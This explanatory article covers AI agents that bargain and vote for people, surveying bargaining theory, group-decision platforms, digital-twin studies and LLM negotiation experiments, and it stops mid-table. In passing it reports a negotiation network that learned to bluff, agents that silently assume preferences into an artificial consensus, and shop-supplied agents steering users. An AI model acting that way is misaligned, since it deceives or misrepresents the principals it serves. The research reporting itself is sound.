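# AI agents that bargain and decide for groups: how they work, how they fail, and what the evidence shows

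## How AI agents act for a group, and what counts as a good outcome

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal on someone's behalf by taking actions such as sending messages, making offers, placing orders or casting votes. Most current agents run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People have begun to use agents for decisions that involve more than one person. In Project Deal, a trial market, agents bought and sold things for real people. The Habermas Machine drafts statements meant to win a divided group's agreement. In both cases, several people with different wishes need one outcome, and software does part of the work they would otherwise have done by haggling, voting or meeting.

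Whether people benefit from handing that work to AI agents depends a lot on how benefit is defined. Economists and voting theorists defined much of the vocabulary decades before the software existed, and a few of their results limit what any agent can do.

### Representatives and mediators

In one arrangement, each person, called a principal, has their own representative agent, which bargains or votes only for them. In the other, a single AI system, called a mediator, serves the whole group and proposes or drafts an outcome.

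Early research mostly studied systems that help the group as a whole. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) lists chat agents that guide a group's discussion, facilitators that manage the conversation and tools that write up a consensus, and contrasts these with the newer idea of an AI that stands in for one member. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) explain in *Habermolt* that a mediator can digest thousands of opinions, but human attention still limits how many people can take part, because they have to write those opinions, read the drafts and come back as the discussion moves on. A representative agent can take part while the person it represents is away. On Habermolt, a public website that Low and colleagues built to try this out, users "need not be present, or even aware" of most of the discussions their agents join, which is both the appeal of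 these agents and an obvious worry.

The arrangements also differ in whom the agent works for. A representative agent works for one side, so a dispute between two principals becomes a dispute between their agents, and it matters whose agent is stronger. A mediator should be neutral, and it matters who runs it. Real systems mix the two. On Habermolt, each user's agent writes an opinion for its principal, may draft a statement for the whole group, and ranks everybody's drafts. A fixed aggregation rule, which turns individual preferences into one group choice, then picks the winner.

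These systems all go through the same steps. The system first learns what each person wants; Habermolt's agents interview their users and keep a written memory of the answers. Then it either bargains, with agents trading offers until they agree, or aggregates, with a rule combining everyone's rankings. Somebody must approve the result, either by accepting it at the end or by setting a mandate beforehand that limits what the agent may commit its principal to. The last step is to check whether the agent did what its principal would have wanted. Habermolt does this with a weekly email showing the user the recent action that a second language model scored as most likely to misrepresent them. Mistakes in early steps carry into later ones, so if the interview gets a person's wishes wrong, even an agent that bargains well will pursue the wrong outcome.

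### A worked case

Two university departments, A and B, have to divide the hours of a shared laboratory and the money in a joint fund. They can split either one in any proportion. Each department divides 100 points between the two according to how important they are to it. Department A gives 70 points to the laboratory and 30 to the money, while Department B gives 30 to the laboratory and 70 to the money.

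A department's reservation value is the worst result it would accept rather than walk away. Suppose for now that neither department gets anything if the talks fail, so both reservation values are zero. The obvious compromise, halving everything, gives each department 35 + 15 = 50 points. If A instead takes all the laboratory hours and B takes all the money, each gets 70. The surplus, the total gain from a deal compared with no deal, is 100 points under the even split and 140 under the trade. The even split captures 71% of the available surplus, although it looks fair.

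Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. The even split fails this test, since both departments would do better with the trade. But the test is weak. If A takes everything, A has 100 points and B has none, and this outcome also passes because any concession to B would leave A with fewer points.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing among efficient outcomes by multiplying together each party's gain over its reservation value and picking the outcome with the largest product. Any deal that leaves one party with no gain scores zero, and lopsided deals score low. The Nash product also works when the parties measure their gains in different units, whereas adding A's points to B's only makes sense if a point means the same to both. If B had counted in units ten times smaller, every product would be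 ten times larger and the ranking of the outcomes would not change.

Now give A an outside offer, say laboratory time at another university, worth 55 points.

| Outcome | A | B | Total | Nash product, no outside offer | Nash product, A has 55 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve both | 50 | 50 | 100 | 2,500 | A walks away |
| A takes the hours, B the money | 70 | 70 | 140 | 4,900 | 1,050 |
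| The same, but A also gets a quarter of the money | 77.5 | 52.5 | 130 | 4,069 | 1,181 |
| A takes everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The even split is now a losing deal for A, meaning A would be better off with no deal. The Nash product is now largest when A gets a quarter of the money, which lowers B's score by 17.5 points, raises A's by only 7.5, and shrinks the total. Even in a toy example, "the best deal" has at least two meanings, the largest total and the largest Nash product, and an agent's designer has to pick one.

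### Four yardsticks

The share of the possible surplus that a deal achieves is the easiest measure to define. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) used it in an experiment in which 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had private values for the colours, and the experimenters divided each group's gains by the largest gains possible in that game. They could calculate that maximum only because they had assigned the values themselves, and outside a laboratory no one has all of that information.

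The division of the surplus needs its own measure, because the total can rise while one party loses. In the table, a mediator told to maximise total points would refuse A the extra quarter of the money, while one told to maximise the Nash product would grant it.

Fidelity is how closely an agent's choices match those its principal would have made. Under a strict version, which Low and colleagues credit to Jarrett and co-authors, an agent is faithful if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached had the principal taken part. If A would have settled for the even split and A's agent finds the trade worth 70, the agent fails this test even though A is better off. Fidelity makes most sense where no independent measure of gain exists, as with political opinions, and less sense where the principal simply wants the most money for a used bicycle.

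A group's outcome can also be judged by whether people accept the process that produced it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) draws on organisational research that separates the perceived fairness of a procedure from the fairness of its result. People can resent a good result that they had no hand in. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, players' preferences did not match their gains. Every player tried three kinds of help from the same underlying model: an Advisor that suggested moves, a Coach that commented on the player's own moves, and a Delegate that played the turn itself. 44% of players preferred the Advisor and 19% the Delegate, yet groups gained significantly more surplus only when they had access to the Delegate. The AI's proposals were better than the players' own under all three, but with the Advisor and the Coach people edited, overrode or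 ignored them. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is one stylised game, and the players had no personal attachment to the chips they traded. Even so, a system that people dislike using is unlikely to keep producing gains after a trial, because people may stop using it.

### Better than what?

Suppose agents acting for the two departments reach a deal worth 60 points to each. Together the departments gain 120 points compared with no deal, which is 86% of the 140 points available under the best possible allocation. If the department heads would otherwise have split everything evenly, the agents left them better off. If the heads knew each other well enough to have found the best trade themselves, the agents left each of them 10 points worse off.

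Almost any agent looks good compared with no deal, since every agreement that both sides prefer to walking away passes. Comparing the outcome with the best possible allocation is a much stricter test and requires knowing everybody's true values. For someone deciding whether to delegate, the useful comparison is with people bargaining for themselves, which is the hardest of the three to make in real markets. To measure how well human negotiators do in the wholesale used-car trade, Larsen, in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, first had to estimate or bound the hidden values of buyers and sellers from about 265,000 sequences of offers and counteroffers. Evaluations of AI agents seldom have data like that.

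Many people would never take part in a vote or public consultation. For them, the right comparison is with having no input, so even a mediocre representative agent may be an improvement, as long as it does not express views they would reject.

### Worthwhile trades that fail

Some losses are not the agent's fault. Suppose a seller has one object and a buyer might want it. Each knows only their own value for the object, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Trade is worthwhile whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can produce every worthwhile trade and no others if both sides are free to stay out, nobody outside puts in money, and each side bargains in its own interest.

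The reason is that getting both sides to be honest takes more money than the trade generates. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000), a survey of the field, derives the theorem as follows. A procedure can make honesty the best policy for each side, whatever the other does, by giving each of them the entire gain from the trade. The buyer pays only what the object is worth to the seller, and the seller receives what it is worth to the buyer. Neither can then profit from a lie, but the gain is paid out twice, so every trade leaves a shortfall equal to the gain. Entry fees can't cover the shortfall, because a seller with a value of 1 or a buyer with a value of 0 expects nothing from the talks and would refuse any fee, and nobody can tell these people from the rest. In this example the shortfall averages 1/6 for each meeting of buyer and seller, which is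 also the average gain that perfect trading would produce. Any other efficient procedure runs into the same shortfall.

Sellers tend to ask for more than their true value, and buyers tend to offer less. Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* analyses a simple rule in which a buyer and a seller each submit a sealed price and, if the buyer's is higher, trade halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing strategy alone, the seller asks two thirds of their value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two thirds of theirs plus 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.4 then asks about 0.52, and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48. They don't trade, although a trade would have produced a gain of 0.2.

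With these strategies, a trade happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, so 7 in every 16 worthwhile trades fail. The failed trades are those with the smallest gains, so the procedure still realises 27/32 of the possible gains, or 84%. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure can do better in this setting.

A more skilled negotiator does not raise that limit, and neither does a mediator. Part of the proof is the revelation principle. For every equilibrium of every bargaining game, one can construct an equivalent procedure in which both sides report their values in confidence to a coordinator, who then works out the result. Such a coordinator is effectively a mediator, so the limit applies to mediators directly. Representative agents that never lie to each other would not help either, because a principal who stands to gain by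 misstating its value can do so when briefing the agent.

A mediator with interests of its own does worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite also analysed a broker who controls the only channel between buyer and seller and wants the largest profit. This broker lets the trade through only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, which by the same calculation realises half of the possible gains. The result is relevant to any plan to let a commercial platform mediate.

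The theorem applies only when there is real doubt about whether a worthwhile trade exists. If everyone knows that the buyer values the object more than the seller does, they can trade efficiently at a fixed price between the two values. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia) shows that two parties can also trade efficiently if they are averse enough to risk, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price loses no more than half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Ausubel and colleagues report that competition also reduces the loss. In a market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the loss falls roughly with the square of the number of traders on each side, so ten times as many traders means about a hundredth of the inefficiency.

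People can also bargain more efficiently than the theoretical ceiling allows, which matters for any comparison with agents. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002), players talked before making offers. Efficiency rose above the level of any equilibrium, especially when they talked face to face, because pairs used the conversation to agree on a single price that reflected both values. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* (Saran) reconciles this with theory by assuming that a small share of people always tell the truth about their values. If the advantage comes from this honesty, an agent that routinely keeps its principal's reservation value secret would lose that advantage.

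### Majorities that go round in circles

Combining people's preferences by majority vote can also fail to produce a clear winner. Suppose three residents are choosing between a park, a library and a swimming pool. Ana ranks them park, library, pool. Ben ranks them library, pool, park, and Chloe ranks them pool, park, library. By two votes to one, the group prefers the park to the library, the library to the pool, and the pool to the park. Every option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If the park faces the library first, the park wins that vote and then loses to the pool. If the library faces the pool first, the library wins that vote and then loses to the park.

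The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. When there are at least three options, no rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet all three of these conditions: if everybody prefers one option to another, the group does too; the group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two; and no single person's ranking always prevails.

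Designers therefore choose which requirement to give up. Habermolt uses the Schulze method, which compares options by the strongest chain of majority victories leading from one to the other. For Ana, Ben and Chloe every victory is two to one, so the method returns a three-way tie. In other cases it usually finds a winner, but the group's order of two options can depend on a third. This matters on Habermolt because any agent can add a draft at any time. The platform places each new draft in the middle of every existing agent's ranking and recomputes the result, and in principle a draft that cannot win could change which older draft wins.

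Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings, which don't show how strongly people feel, so it doesn't cover points like those of the two departments. But someone has to ask people for their points, and anyone who knows how the system will use them has a reason to exaggerate.

### The case for cheap bargaining

Delegation can still be a good idea, because people often never start bargains that would benefit them. If the time and irritation of negotiating amount to a loss of 60 points for each of the two departments, an even split worth 50 is not worth the trouble. It becomes worthwhile if an agent reduces that loss to 5.

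Transaction costs are the costs of using markets, such as those of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that they explain much about which activities go on inside firms and which go through markets. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, applies the idea to AI agents, which might do these tasks for almost nothing. A person negotiates with one landlord at a time and wants to finish quickly. An agent is limited by computing power, so it could start on rentals for the summer of 2027 in January 2026 and keep many negotiations open at once. Cheap agents might also make it practical to use procedures that economists admire but few markets use. One of them, deferred acceptance, matches people to jobs or partners so that no two of them would rather have each other than the match they got. It needs everyone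 to rank all the candidates, which hardly anyone has the patience to do, but an agent could do it for them.

Shahidi and colleagues have many reservations and call the net effect on welfare an empirical question. An agent that writes job applications for free helps its user until everyone has one and employers receive more applications than they can handle. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences for the same goods, but those differences largely persisted. Sellers may respond to smarter shoppers with more confusing prices. Even where the surplus grows, efficiency does not determine who gets it, and an agent supplied by a shop may steer its user towards what the shop wants to sell.

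Other work narrows the claim further. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, treats private information as a fundamental transaction cost, which easier communication does not remove. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) examines a case in which even costless negotiation would change nothing. Firms that automate harm one another through the market for their products, but a pact among all of them falls apart because each has an incentive to automate regardless of what the others do. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), an early test of language-model agents that draw up their own binding agreements in a bargaining task, found that they performed poorly in asymmetric settings.

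The first problem, though, is that the agent may not know what its principal wants. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two causes. People cannot fully state what they want, and the agent may misread what they do state. How much this matters depends on the task. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so the agent needs to know only how the client weighs one against the other. A buyer may care about the commute, schools, light, garden and resale value all at once, and small errors in reporting such complicated preferences can affect everything the agent does next.

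## Finding out what each person wants

An agent can ask its principal what they want, watch what they do, or predict it from what they have said before. Asking uses up the time delegation was supposed to save. Predicting takes none of the principal's time, but it produces mistakes the principal may never notice.

### Ways of learning preferences

The quickest instruction to give is a limit, such as "don't pay more than £400 for the bicycle". A limit is nearly enough when the agent is bargaining only over price, but not when it is bargaining over several things. An agent can't apply Department A's limit of 55 points, for example, unless it knows how many points a tenth of the laboratory hours is worth. A principal who exaggerates their limit can also miss a worthwhile deal.

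A person can rank the features they want in a few minutes. Someone looking for a flat might put a garden first, then a short commute, a second bedroom and parking. The agent can then choose between two flats that differ in only one feature, but it can't tell whether the person would prefer a flat with the garden and parking or one with the short commute and second bedroom. Ranking every combination of features would answer this, but four features make 16 combinations and ten make 1,024.

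Pairwise questions can get around this, because they can be about trades. Suppose the agent asks Department A whether it would give up a tenth of the hours for a quarter of the money. A would lose 7 points and gain 7.5, so it agrees. When the agent offers a fifth of the money instead, worth 6 points, A refuses. The agent can work out from these two answers that A puts between 67 and 71 of its 100 points on the laboratory. The drawback is that this method can take many questions. Ten options make 45 pairs. Consistent answers make some questions unnecessary, since someone who prefers the park to the library and the library to the pool must prefer the park to the pool, but even the best sorting procedure can need 22. Skipping questions this way also means that one careless answer can misplace several options.

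An interview can bring out things that the designer never thought to ask about. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer question 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhoods to their views on policing. They paid each person $60 for the interview and a first round of surveys. Few people would give an interview that long just to have an agent sell a bicycle, but a much shorter one may be enough. When Park and colleagues revised the study in 2026, they deleted a random 80% of each transcript, leaving about 24 minutes of talk. A language model reading the remainder still predicted 67.1% of people's survey answers, against 69.4% with the whole interview. An actual 24-minute interview would probably do less well, because random pieces of a long conversation probably cover more subjects than a short conversation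 does. Project Swap, a trial market, used five-minute interviews. The interview also has to be relevant to the agent's task. Park and colleagues remark that an interview about fashion would be a waste of money if the task concerns exercise.

An agent can infer what its principal wants from past behaviour, which takes none of the principal's time and shows what people do as well as what they claim. Park and colleagues point to earlier work in which a model accurately predicted people's later behaviour from a record of their everyday computer use, which they had agreed to share. The typical error is to mistake the effect of circumstances for a preference. For example, a tenant who has always rented small flats may have wanted large ones but lacked the money. The record is also intrusive, and a person in a new situation may have no relevant history.

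Finally, a developer can fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on chosen examples, in this case people's earlier answers. This needs data from many people. The model also tends to fall back on what people in general would answer, and ordinary accuracy scores can hide this.

### Scoring fidelity

Suppose a principal ranks ten options and the agent, without seeing the result, ranks them too. The simplest measure of fidelity is p, the share of the 45 pairs that both put in the same order. Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation, subtracts the share they put in opposite orders:

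tau = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

An agent that matches 36 of the 45 pairs has a p of 80% and a tau of 0.6. A random ranking matches half the pairs on average, which gives a tau of 0. But nearly one random ranking in five matches at least 28 pairs, or 62%, so a respectable score for one person can be luck. An evaluation therefore needs many principals or many rankings from each.

Chance is also too easy a baseline. If 80% of people prefer a park to a car park, an agent that gives everybody the popular answer scores 80% on that pair without using any information about its principal. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict individuals' personality scores from text they had written, and found that in many set-ups the predictions stayed close to the population average, or to the model's default, even where the average error was low. In Park and colleagues'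 data, giving everyone the sample average for personality traits produced an error of 0.65 points on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as a simulation given only a person's demographic details.

Predictions of people's answers can't be expected to reach 100% accuracy, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. Asking them the same questions again two weeks later gives a realistic upper limit. An agent told to use its own judgement in the interest of the person it represents needs a different test.

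### Representatives that lead to the same result

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that an agent representing someone in a group shouldn't be judged by how closely it copies that person's responses. They argue that this standard is too strict in one way, because the agent needn't match the person's wording when it doesn't affect the decision, and too lenient in another, because small deviations can grow over several rounds of discussion.

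Their own standard is whether the group reaches the same outcome with agents as it would with the real people. The test compares how much each participant would value the outcome, on average over repeated runs, when the real people take part in the group's procedure and when agents replace some or all of them. The bigger the difference, the worse the representation. In the full definition, the score is the largest difference across every procedure and every way of valuing outcomes under consideration. Two different outcomes can therefore count as equivalent if people would value them equally.

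Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on data collected for the Habermas Machine. In each session, three to five people in the UK wrote opinions on a political question, then read and critiqued a draft group statement from an AI mediator, which revised the draft using their critiques. They trained models to write the critiques in people's place, using 1,332 sessions, and tested them on 330 others with different people and different questions. The models had 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

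One example shows the effect of training and model size. A participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people away. The small model, after training, wrote that it agreed and that the draft captured the nuances. The larger one also wrote that it agreed, but added that the tax shouldn't be so severe that people would leave. When trained models replaced one participant or the whole group, the revised statements scored about as well as those written from the real critiques. Untrained models made the statements clearly worse. Training on a person's opinions and critiques on other questions also worked much better than training on their demographic details.

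The test has a few weaknesses. No participant judged the agents. Instead, a second model estimated how much people would agree with each statement, and a third, larger one compared the statements. Jarrett and colleagues also noticed that the mediator tends to ignore outlying critiques, so replacing one person with an agent made little difference, whichever model was used. This is a problem for the definition, because any agent will faithfully represent a person whom the procedure ignores. Replacing the whole group was a harder test, and the large trained model did notably better on it than the others. Jarrett and colleagues built the agents to simulate procedures before they are used, and say they do not advocate replacing people in actual decisions.

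### Simulating individuals

Park and colleagues tested how well a language model can predict one person's answers across many subjects. In the 2024 version, the model read a transcript of an interview with the person, then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, as that person would. It picked the same answer as the person 69% of the time. People matched their own answers 81% of the time two weeks later, and dividing 69 by 81 gives the headline figure of 85%. The simulations were less personal than that figure suggests, since a model that knew only age, gender, race and politics reached 71% on the same scale.

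The 2026 revision used the same participants and a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. It also removed survey questions that closely resembled interview questions and added more comparisons.

| What the simulation had to work with | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Survey answers on other questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
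| Interview and survey answers, with a smaller model fine-tuned on participants' responses | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Interview and survey answers together close about two thirds of the gap between predictions from demographic details and the person's own consistency. Interviews predicted better than survey answers in the 2024 version, but the two tie in the revision. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, which develops such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

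Evidence from other tests is mixed on how much of this accuracy is specific to the individual. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that simulations built from Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to a long series of questionnaires, reach about 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeat their own answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that such simulations captured individuals only minimally better than empty personas did. Park and colleagues found part of the same problem. Their simulations built from demographic details agreed with a simulation that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time, but with the actual person only 61% of the time. When they added interview and survey answers, agreement with the uninformed simulation fell to 64% and agreement with the person rose to 73%. The criticism therefore seems right for simulations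 built from thin profiles, and less so for those built from rich ones.

The simulations were weakest at predicting behaviour with money at stake, which matters most for bargaining. Participants played five games, such as dividing a sum with a stranger or deciding how much to pay into a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prompted simulations had an error of 0.27 to 0.29, about the same as guessing the average choice (0.28). Two hours of interview didn't reduce the error. The simulated choices were also closer than people's real ones to those that would earn the most, so an agent built this way may treat its principal as more calculating than they are. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but only because the model gave nearly everyone the same answer. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21.

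### Who gets misrepresented

AI predicts some people's views more accurately than others'. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reports more accurate predictions for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate habits of religious attendance. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, describes studies in which AI estimates stereotyped groups, were less accurate for Republican views than for Democratic ones, and understated disagreement. If agents vote for everyone and predict moderates' views more accurately, moderates will have more influence on the outcome.

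Better information narrows some of these gaps. In the 2026 revision by Park and colleagues, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 percentage points with demographic details alone and 2.7 with interviews and survey answers. The gap by political ideology fell from 7.9 points to 5.2, and those groups differ by the same 5.2 points in how consistently they answer the survey themselves. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9. The 2024 version reported that interviews reduced racial and political bias. In the revision, interviews alone did not significantly reduce the political gap, and they widened the racial gap by 1.8 points. The study also provides little evidence about the least educated, because people without a high school degree made up 2.3% of the sample against a target of 10.6%.

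### Questions the answers don't settle

Even a perfect record of someone's answers may not settle a new question, as with the two flats. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice when this happens. They generated artificial preferences, including complete rankings, rankings with missing items, rankings with ties and sets of pairwise comparisons. They then asked matched questions that the preferences either settled or left open. The correct response to an open question was that nobody could tell. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b 30 times on each type of question. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

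On packages like the two flats, the models almost always picked one, even though the rankings didn't settle which was better. With complete rankings of 50 items, three of the four models never recognised that the comparison was open, and GPT-5.2 recognised it 17% of the time. All four were right every time when one package clearly beat the other, so they understood the task. In the unsettled cases, they nearly always chose the package with the highest-ranked item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained 20. They said this rule was an assumption in at most 17% of responses.

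Guessing is sometimes reasonable, since someone who names five favourite restaurants probably likes them better than the ones they left out. But a principal can't correct an assumption they don't know about. Letting the models write and run programs made no difference on these questions, because they wrote the same assumption into the programs.

The harm grows when many agents make the same guess. Suppose 100 residents all rank a park first, then a library, a pool and a bicycle shed. The council offers two packages, the park with the shed or the library with the pool. The rankings don't show which package each resident prefers, and the residents might split evenly. Agents that follow the top item would vote 100 to 0 for the park and the shed. Hosseini and colleagues call such a result an "artificial consensus". They did not run a vote with real people, but they ran a similar test in which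 they asked models how many people preferred one option to another. GPT-5.2 counted correctly every time from complete rankings of 50 items, but 40% of the time when some rankings left items out. Most of its wrong counts matched the count you would get by assuming that anyone who ranked only one of the two options preferred that option.

In a related pattern, simulations of real people give less varied answers than the people themselves. Park and colleagues found that simulations built from demographic details had 70% of the spread in people's actual answers, and those built from interviews and surveys had 87%. The simulated people's attitudes also followed political ideology more closely than real people's do. Park and colleagues warn that both distortions can occur even when a model predicts each individual well.

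### Asking again or guessing

An agent should interrupt its principal when the chance of guessing wrong, multiplied by the cost of a wrong guess, exceeds the cost of the interruption. The difficulty is that agents are bad at estimating the first number. Hosseini and colleagues measured something close to this trade-off by adding an option, "not enough information to decide", to questions about pairs of items. The models had to find out whether a chain of stated preferences connected the two. These are the results with 100 items and 150 stated comparisons:

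| Model | Settled pairs, correct without the option | Settled pairs, correct with it | Open pairs, recognised without the option | Open pairs, recognised with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Giving Gemini the option to abstain had no downside, but with Claude it replaced one kind of error with another. Suppose that ten of 100 such questions are open. Without the option, Claude answers all 100 and gets those ten wrong. With it, Claude abstains on those ten but also, if all its failures on settled questions are abstentions, on about 60 that it could have answered correctly. If each abstention meant a message to the principal, Claude would interrupt needlessly six times for every mistake avoided. That is worth it before buying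 a house but probably not when choosing a restaurant. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b would have interrupted constantly either way, because they stopped searching before they found the longer chains.

Those questions were unusually hard because the settled pairs needed a long chain of inference. On rankings, the option rarely stopped models from answering questions they could answer. The experiment also had no real principals, who might ignore their tenth message of the day or answer it carelessly.

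A designer can avoid part of the problem by using an ordinary program, instead of the language model, to check whether a person's ranking settles a choice between two packages of equal size. This works as long as the value of one item doesn't depend on having another. The program compares the best item in each package, then the second best, and so on. If one package wins or ties every comparison, the agent can go ahead without asking. For the two flats, the garden ranks above the short commute but the parking ranks below the second bedroom, so the agent has to ask.

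An agent may need to ask people what they want more than once, because their answers change. People in the study by Park and colleagues changed about one survey answer in five within two weeks, so an agent that works from an old interview will sometimes be wrong about things its principal told it directly. A signed mandate can require the agent to check again before making commitments that are hard to undo.

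## Setting up an agent to bargain

Once an agent has learned what its principal wants, someone has to choose its language model, write its instructions, and decide how it makes offers and when it may accept one. Companies including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan (2026). In experiments, these setup choices changed who got most of the surplus, and some led agents to accept deals that lost their principals money.

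### The parts of a negotiator

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had agents bargain over a supply contract. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer is a shop that resells it for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The shop knows whether its customers will want about 80 units or about 40, but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely.

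Each agent starts with private instructions that give its role, goal, profit formula and the facts its side would know. On its turn, the language model fills in a form. The public part contains an action (propose, accept or reject), the quantity and payment if it is proposing, and a short message to the other side. The private part contains the model's reasoning, which the other side never sees. The form separates talk from commitment, so a remark such as "we could probably go lower" doesn't bind anyone. This works only if agents fill in the fields correctly. In four deals, GPT-4o-mini entered a price per unit instead of the total payment.

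An agent also needs a reservation value and a deadline. Here the reservation value is zero profit, since neither side has another offer, and the talks end after ten rounds if the agents haven't reached a deal. Without a deadline, two agents could trade tiny concessions indefinitely.

The last part is the profit check, which compares an offer with the reservation value before the agent accepts it. Liang and Xu left this check to the language model and told it only not to accept a loss, because they wanted to see how models bargain without the safeguards that companies add. The check can be hard when profit depends on demand. Suppose the seller offers 60 units for $2,400, or $40 each. The seller's check is easy, since the units cost $1,800 to make and it gains $600. The shop seems to gain $20 a unit, but if demand is low, it will sell only about 40 of the 60 units, take in about $2,395 and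 lose $5.

### One negotiation, offer by offer

Suppose Departments A and B each use an agent to negotiate how to divide the laboratory hours and the joint fund. As before, A gives 70 of its 100 points to the hours, B gives 70 to the money, and only A has an outside offer, worth 55 points. Each agent knows only its own side's figures. The agents take turns making offers, and the talks end after the fourth.

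| Offer | Made by | A's share of the hours | A's share of the money | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100% | 60% | 88 | 28 |
| 2 | B | 50% | 0% | 35 | 85 |
| 3 | A | 100% | 25% | 77.5 | 52.5 |
| 4 | B | 100% | 0% | 70 | 70 |

A's agent opens with a high demand and a message saying that A's researchers depend on the laboratory. B's agent would gain 28 points by accepting, but it refuses because three offers are left, and it asks for all the money and half of the hours. An ordinary program calculates that this counteroffer is worth 35 points to A. Because that is less than 55, the program would block A's agent from accepting even if the language model tried to.

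B asked for all the money but only half of the hours, so money probably matters more to B. A's agent therefore keeps its claim to the hours and cuts its claim to the money from 60% to 25%. A has now asked for all the hours twice, so B's agent can infer that hours probably matter more to A. B's agent, which makes the last offer, gives up the hours, keeps all the money and points out that the talks end here. A's agent accepts because 70 points is better than the 55 it could get elsewhere.

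If B's agent had known about A's outside offer, it could have pushed harder by offering A 80% of the hours and none of the money. That deal is worth 56 points to A, slightly more than leaving, and 76 to B. A's agent protected 14 points by keeping its reservation value secret. The five-offer limit also mattered, because A's agent would have made the last offer.

### Negotiators before language models

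Earlier programs bargained without any use of language, and many followed a fixed schedule of concessions. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, trace a classic version to work by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings in 1998. The program begins with an opening price and moves towards its limit as the deadline approaches:

offer = opening + (limit − opening) × t^k

Here t is the share of the available time that has passed, from 0 to 1, and k controls the timing of concessions. Suppose a program opens at £300 for a bicycle and may pay up to £400. If k is 1, it concedes steadily and offers £350 halfway through. If k is 3, it offers about £313 halfway through and makes most of its concession near the end. Researchers call this a boulware strategy, after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for making unions one firm offer. If k is 1/3, the program offers about £379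 halfway through, and researchers call it a conceder.

A program like this never exceeds its limit or makes arithmetic errors. But it can't find out that the seller would accept a lower price if the buyer collects the bicycle today, unless its designer included the collection date.

Since 2010, researchers have compared negotiating programs in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. Entrants typically exchange structured offers covering several issues and try to infer an opponent's preferences from its offers.

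For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis and colleagues instead trained a neural network on written conversations in which two people divided a few objects, such as books and hats, that they valued differently. The network then practised against a copy of itself and received a reward for good deals. Although nobody had programmed it to bluff, it learned to show interest in an object that was worth nothing to it and later give the object up as if this were a concession. Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, combined a language model with a separate planning program. Most of today's agents need no special training in bargaining, because designers give written instructions to a general-purpose model.

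### Choosing the model

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set of 2,160, each model bargained against a copy of itself. Liang and Xu set the costs, prices and demand, so they could calculate the best possible contract and how quickly perfectly rational bargainers would agree. They grouped the models into three tiers by strength.

| Models | Talks ending in a deal | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus | Losing deals |
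|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
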